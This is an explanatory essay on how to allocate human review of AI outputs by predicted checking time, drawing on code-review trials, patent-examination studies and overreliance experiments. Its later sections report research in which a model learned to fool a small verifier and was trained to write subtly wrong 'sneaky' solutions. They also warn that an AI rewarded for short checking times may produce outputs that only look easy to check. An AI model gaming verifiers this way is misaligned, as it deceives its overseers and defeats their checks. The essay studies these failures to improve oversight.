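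Meta has tried two ways of directing code reviewers' attention. One uses a model to suggest a next change that the reviewer is likely to want to review. Meta reports a 17% increase in review actions per day, such as comments and approvals, but this doesn't measure how thorough the reviews were. Reviewers may also prefer easy changes.

The other sends the riskiest changes to an extra reviewer. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial on 15,794 changes, the 5% that a language model rated most likely to cause a failure. The software chose the extra reviewer and prompted authors for a reason if they tried to merge without approval. Reviewers wrote 6.2% more comments and spent about 1% more time actively looking at the changes. Authors abandoned 13% more changes.

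The final version of a change also scored below the risk threshold 9.6% more often, but the same model produced that score, and developers may have edited their code until the warning disappeared. The trial didn't count defects that reached users, so it is unclear how many more errors the extra reviews caught.

In a second trial, the team changed how the software chose the extra reviewer, giving more weight to experience with the relevant code and past work with the author. Active review time rose 10.8%, and the recommended reviewers wrote 9.9% more comments. Paraspatki and colleagues count this as an improvement because the code changes were risky and needed closer review. A model of review time that ignores who does the review would have predicted no difference between the two groups.

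## What happens to the outputs that are expensive to check?

The main objection to allocating review by predicted checking time is that it gives people a reason to avoid outputs that are slow to check. If a rule favours quick checks, long and intricate outputs get the least scrutiny, and those may contain the worst errors. Whether the objection holds depends on whether the rule also accounts for the harm an error could cause.

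### When favouring quick checks does harm

Suppose a reviewer has two hours, 60 summaries that take 2 minutes each to check, and six analyses that take 20 minutes each. The reviewer has time to check either all the summaries or all the analyses. Every output has a 10% chance of containing an error, a check always finds it, and a missed error in a summary causes 30 minutes of later work. The table shows the expected minutes of later work that each choice prevents.

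| Cost of missing an error in an analysis | Check the summaries | Check the analyses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 180 | 120 |
| 300 minutes | 180 | 180 |
| 1,200 minutes | 180 | 720 |

A reviewer who starts with the quickest outputs checks the summaries in every case. In the last row, this prevents 180 minutes of loss but fails to prevent another 720. The objection holds here because harm rises with checking time, and the rule doesn't take harm into account. Ranking outputs by loss prevented per minute of checking avoids the mistake by putting the analyses first.

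In the first row, both rules put the summaries first. That is the better choice, even though an error in an analysis causes almost seven times the loss of an error in a summary. An analysis takes ten times as long to check, so it should be checked first only if its expected loss is more than ten times that of a summary.

Long outputs also usually contain more errors. If errors and checking time both grow in proportion to length, an hour of checking finds about as many errors in one long report as in thirty short summaries. Reviewers should then check the report first only if each of its errors does more harm. For intricate outputs, checking time can grow faster than length. A reviewer who compares every claim with every other has 45 pairs to check in a document with 10 claims and 780 in one with 40.

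A rule that includes harm requires someone to estimate the harm in advance. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) suggests that this is sometimes possible. Drug patents that later went to court already clearly differed from other drug patents while the US Patent Office was examining them, and the article argues for examining such important patents more thoroughly. But among the patents that reached court, those that judges struck down as wrongly granted had looked much the same during examination as those that survived.

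### When difficult checks get too little time

Patent examination provides good evidence on hurried checking, although examiners review applications from inventors, not AI outputs. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied over a million US applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, including the search for earlier inventions. They must grant an application unless they can give a reason to reject it, so an incomplete search makes approval more likely.

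Patent examiners get less time per application as they move up the pay scale. For an application in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the junior grade GS-7 to 23.4 at the senior grade GS-14, according to the working-paper version of Frakes and Wasserman (2014). The study followed individual examiners through these promotions and controlled for years of experience. As their time roughly halved, their grant rates rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The share of rejections based on obviousness, which take especially long to prepare, fell by about 5 points. Examiners also supplied a smaller share of the earlier work cited in each patent, which suggests that they searched less.

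The extra patents also seem to be weaker. Frakes and Wasserman looked at US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by examiners at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to have been allowed by both foreign offices than those granted by examiners at GS-7. Frakes and Wasserman describe allowance by both offices as a rough proxy for validity.

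Less supervision after promotion might also explain some of the change, but the formal rules on supervision loosen only at the last two promotions, and grant rates rise at earlier ones too. Grant rates also gradually fall again the longer examiners stay at a senior grade, which fits examiners learning to work within a new time limit better than examiners becoming careless.

*Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (Wilson-deGrazia, 2019) is more positive about senior examiners. It finds that they approve more applications at the first decision, and it attributes most of this increase to learning, without any loss of quality. But it also finds that quality differs between junior examiners and those at GS-14. First-decision approvals are only part of the grant rate, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

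Time pressure seems to harm review most where checking is hardest. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) compared patents on a drug's active ingredient with secondary patents, which cover features such as how patients take the drug. An active ingredient has a defined chemical structure that examiners can search for, while secondary features take more judgement. Soon after a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points, with no such fall for active-ingredient patents. The effect was stronger when examiners had no access to a European search report on the same invention.

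In 2010 the Patent Office gave all examiners two more hours per application, and the signs of validity for secondary patents improved. Seniority can't explain the improvement, because everyone got the extra time at once. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that 50% more time for secondary drug patents would save more in litigation than it would cost the office. Generic drugs would also reach the market sooner, although lower expected profits might discourage companies from developing some new drugs.

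### When people skip a laborious check

A person assigned to check a difficult output may not check it properly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. The experiments measured how often people accepted its wrong suggestions.

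Three of the experiments varied how easy the suggestions were to check:

- Highlighting the AI's route on the maze led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in large mazes, but made no clear difference in small or medium ones.
- Written directions, such as "left, up, right", worked less well than highlights and seemed no better than showing no route at all.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.

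In the fourth experiment, which varied the reward instead, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the fifth, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand or the mazes were harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and don't simply trust whatever an AI tells them.

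Every wrong route in these experiments crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the error. Explanations in ordinary work can be wrong without containing such a visible error. Nguyen and colleagues found that people checked highlighted answers faster, but the highlighting also made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

### How records of checking time become misleading

A model that predicts checking time is trained only on the reviews that took place and the time reviewers chose to spend on them. If reviewers stop early on long outputs, the logged times are shorter than those outputs need, and the next version of the model predicts shorter times.

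Suppose half of all long reports need 10 minutes of checking and half need 40, but the model can't tell them apart. It predicts the average, 25 minutes, and reviewers stop checking when they reach that time. The log then contains times of 10 and 25 minutes, which average 17.5, so the retrained model predicts 17.5 minutes for every long report.

| Round | Predicted minutes | Average logged minutes | Mean absolute error against the log |
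|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 11.9 | 1.9 |

By the fourth round the model predicts about 12 minutes, less than half the average time the reports need. Its error measured against the log has fallen by three-quarters, so the model would appear to be improving. Real reviewers don't all stop on time, so the drift would probably be slower in practice. Recording whether each reviewer finished or ran out of time would at least reveal the problem.

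Records of errors can be just as misleading because, as Naito points out, institutions respond only to the errors they detect. Suppose 1,000 outputs a month contain 100 errors, and reviewers catch 80. Outputs and errors then double, and the same reviewers, now in a hurry, catch only 40% of the errors. They still catch 80 a month, but they miss 120 instead of 20.

The log has no checking times for outputs that nobody opened. Some very short times may reflect approval without a check, as with the pull requests that developers merged within a minute.

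Old records of checking time become less useful when the AI system changes. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for right answers. The model came to solve more of the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. A predictor fitted to checking times for the early solutions would probably have underestimated the times for the later ones, although the problems were of the same kind. An organisation should therefore collect new timings whenever it changes models.

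### Outputs that only look easy to check

If developers reward an AI system for short predicted checking times, it may learn to produce outputs that look easy to check but aren't. For example, a model that predicts checking time by counting claims and citations would predict a shorter time for a report that left out its sources, even though the reviewer would then have to find them. People can exploit such measures too. If a patent office charged by the number of claims, applicants could write fewer, longer ones.

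Kirchner and colleagues tested a similar reward, though not one based on predicted time. A small model, the verifier, scored how convincing each maths solution was. When the team rewarded a larger model only for high scores, it could learn to get them while solving fewer than one problem in five correctly. This kept working through several rounds of retraining when the verifier was built with a thousandth of the larger model's training compute. With a verifier ten times that size, it stopped working after the first round, at least for as long as the team kept trying.

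The team also trained the larger model to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones had subtler flaws, such as an equation that misrepresented the wording of the problem, and people caught fewer of these flaws. The evidence on people comes from a pilot study that the team calls potentially flawed.

The simplest precaution is to use predicted checking time for planning reviews but not for training the AI. If developers reward short checking times, they should base the reward on measured times and give it only for outputs that turn out to be right.

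### Auditing outputs at random

Random audits can correct the records of both checking times and errors. The organisation groups its outputs by predicted checking time, picks some from each group at random, and asks people to check them without a time limit. It then has to reweight the results, because outputs that are slow to check make up a larger share of the audit than of the organisation's work.

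Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 outputs a month and audits 40 from each of three groups.

| Group | Outputs | Minutes per check | Faulty outputs found in 40 | Estimated faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 8,000 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 10 | 4 | 150 |
| Slow | 500 | 40 | 10 | 125 |

Each audited quick output represents 200 outputs, while each slow one represents 12.5. The estimated total is 675 faulty outputs, or 6.75%. Without reweighting, the estimate would be 13.3% (16 faulty outputs among the 120 audited), almost twice as high. The audit takes about 35 hours, compared with 850 for checking everything.

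The results also show whether the organisation is neglecting outputs that are slow to check. If a missed error wastes 30 minutes in a quick output, 100 in a medium one and 600 in a slow one, slow outputs account for about three-quarters of the expected loss but only 5% of all outputs. Checking a slow output prevents 3.75 minutes of loss per minute of checking, compared with 0.75 for a quick one, so reviewers should start with the slow outputs.

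These estimates are rough. With two faulty outputs in 40, the true fault rate in the quick group could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 17%. Auditing 400 quick outputs would take only 13 hours and would narrow the range to about 3% to 8% if the observed rate stayed at 5%.

Jarmak illustrates a similar problem in testing automated graders of AI agents' work. If 2% of items are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a sample with 40 defective items, missing one changes the rate by only 2.5 points, but the overall results then need reweighting.

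Using the wrong denominator can make an audit almost worthless. Patent Progress (2018), a patent policy blog, describes annual reviews in which supervisors at the US Patent Office checked at least four of each examiner's decisions. The office divided the number of errors they found by the total number of decisions the examiner issued, including those nobody reviewed. If an examiner issued 73 decisions and supervisors found significant errors in all four they checked, the official error rate would be under 5.5%, which counted as "commendable".

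### Limiting the effect of checking time

An organisation can also cap the checking time that it uses to rank outputs. In the example of the 60 summaries and six analyses, suppose the organisation estimates that it loses 200 minutes if it misses an error in an analysis. Each minute of checking then prevents 1.5 minutes of loss for a summary and 1 for an analysis, so the summaries rank first. If the organisation counts every check longer than 10 minutes as 10 minutes when ranking, the score for an analysis rises from 1 to 2 and the analyses rank first.

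If the estimate is right, the cap is a mistake, because with the cap the reviewer prevents 120 minutes of loss instead of 180. But if missing an error in an analysis really loses 1,000 minutes, the reviewer prevents 600 minutes of loss with the cap instead of 180. Risking 60 minutes to gain 420 is worthwhile if the chance of the larger loss is above 12.5%. The cap protects against underestimating harm, so it is less useful to an organisation that knows the harm well.

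Reserving a fixed share of review hours for slow outputs would have a similar effect and be easier to explain to reviewers. Naito instead proposes limiting the total load an institution accepts for review and making submitters who go over the limit wait. This would give submitters a reason to send fewer or simpler documents, but Naito acknowledges that it could delay access and burden some people more than others.

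### Making outputs cheaper to check

Another approach is to train AI systems to write outputs that people can check more quickly. Kirchner and colleagues tried this with maths solutions. They call a model's solutions checkable if the solutions are right, the verifier accepts them, and the verifier rejects any wrong solution that a similar model could write. The last condition distinguishes solutions that are easy to check from those that only look easy to check.

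The team first trained a small verifier to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. It then trained the larger model in two roles, rewarding it for solutions that the verifier accepted. These solutions had to be right in the helpful role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The team trained each new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, so later verifiers were harder to fool.

Over successive rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, people could check them about as well as the model's original solutions, even though the model solved many more problems than it had at first. It still solved fewer than the version trained only to get the right answers, a loss the team calls a "legibility tax". The team suggests that a model might avoid this loss by reasoning in whatever way works best and then writing a separate proof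 for the reader.

The training used the known answers to these grade-school problems to decide which solutions to reward, but a business strategy or a legal analysis has no answer key. The solutions were accurate but hard to follow when the verifier was as large as the main model, and the training became unstable when the verifier was far too small.

Even a large reduction in checking time may not help for long if the number of outputs keeps growing. In Naito's model, halving the time per check has the same effect as doubling the number of reviewers. If the workload grows by 30% a year and nothing else changes, either measure gives reviewers another 2.6 years before they fall behind.

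Computers can do much more of the checking when the output is a formal proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or more than 20 years of full-time work. The Lean community reports in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

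When a computer checks a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people still need to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. This involves far less text than the full proof, so the proof's length barely helps predict how long the human part of the check will take. This method works only when someone can state exactly what a correct output must satisfy, such as a proof following from its assumptions or code meeting a specification. It can't establish that a legal memo hasn't overlooked the client's best argument.
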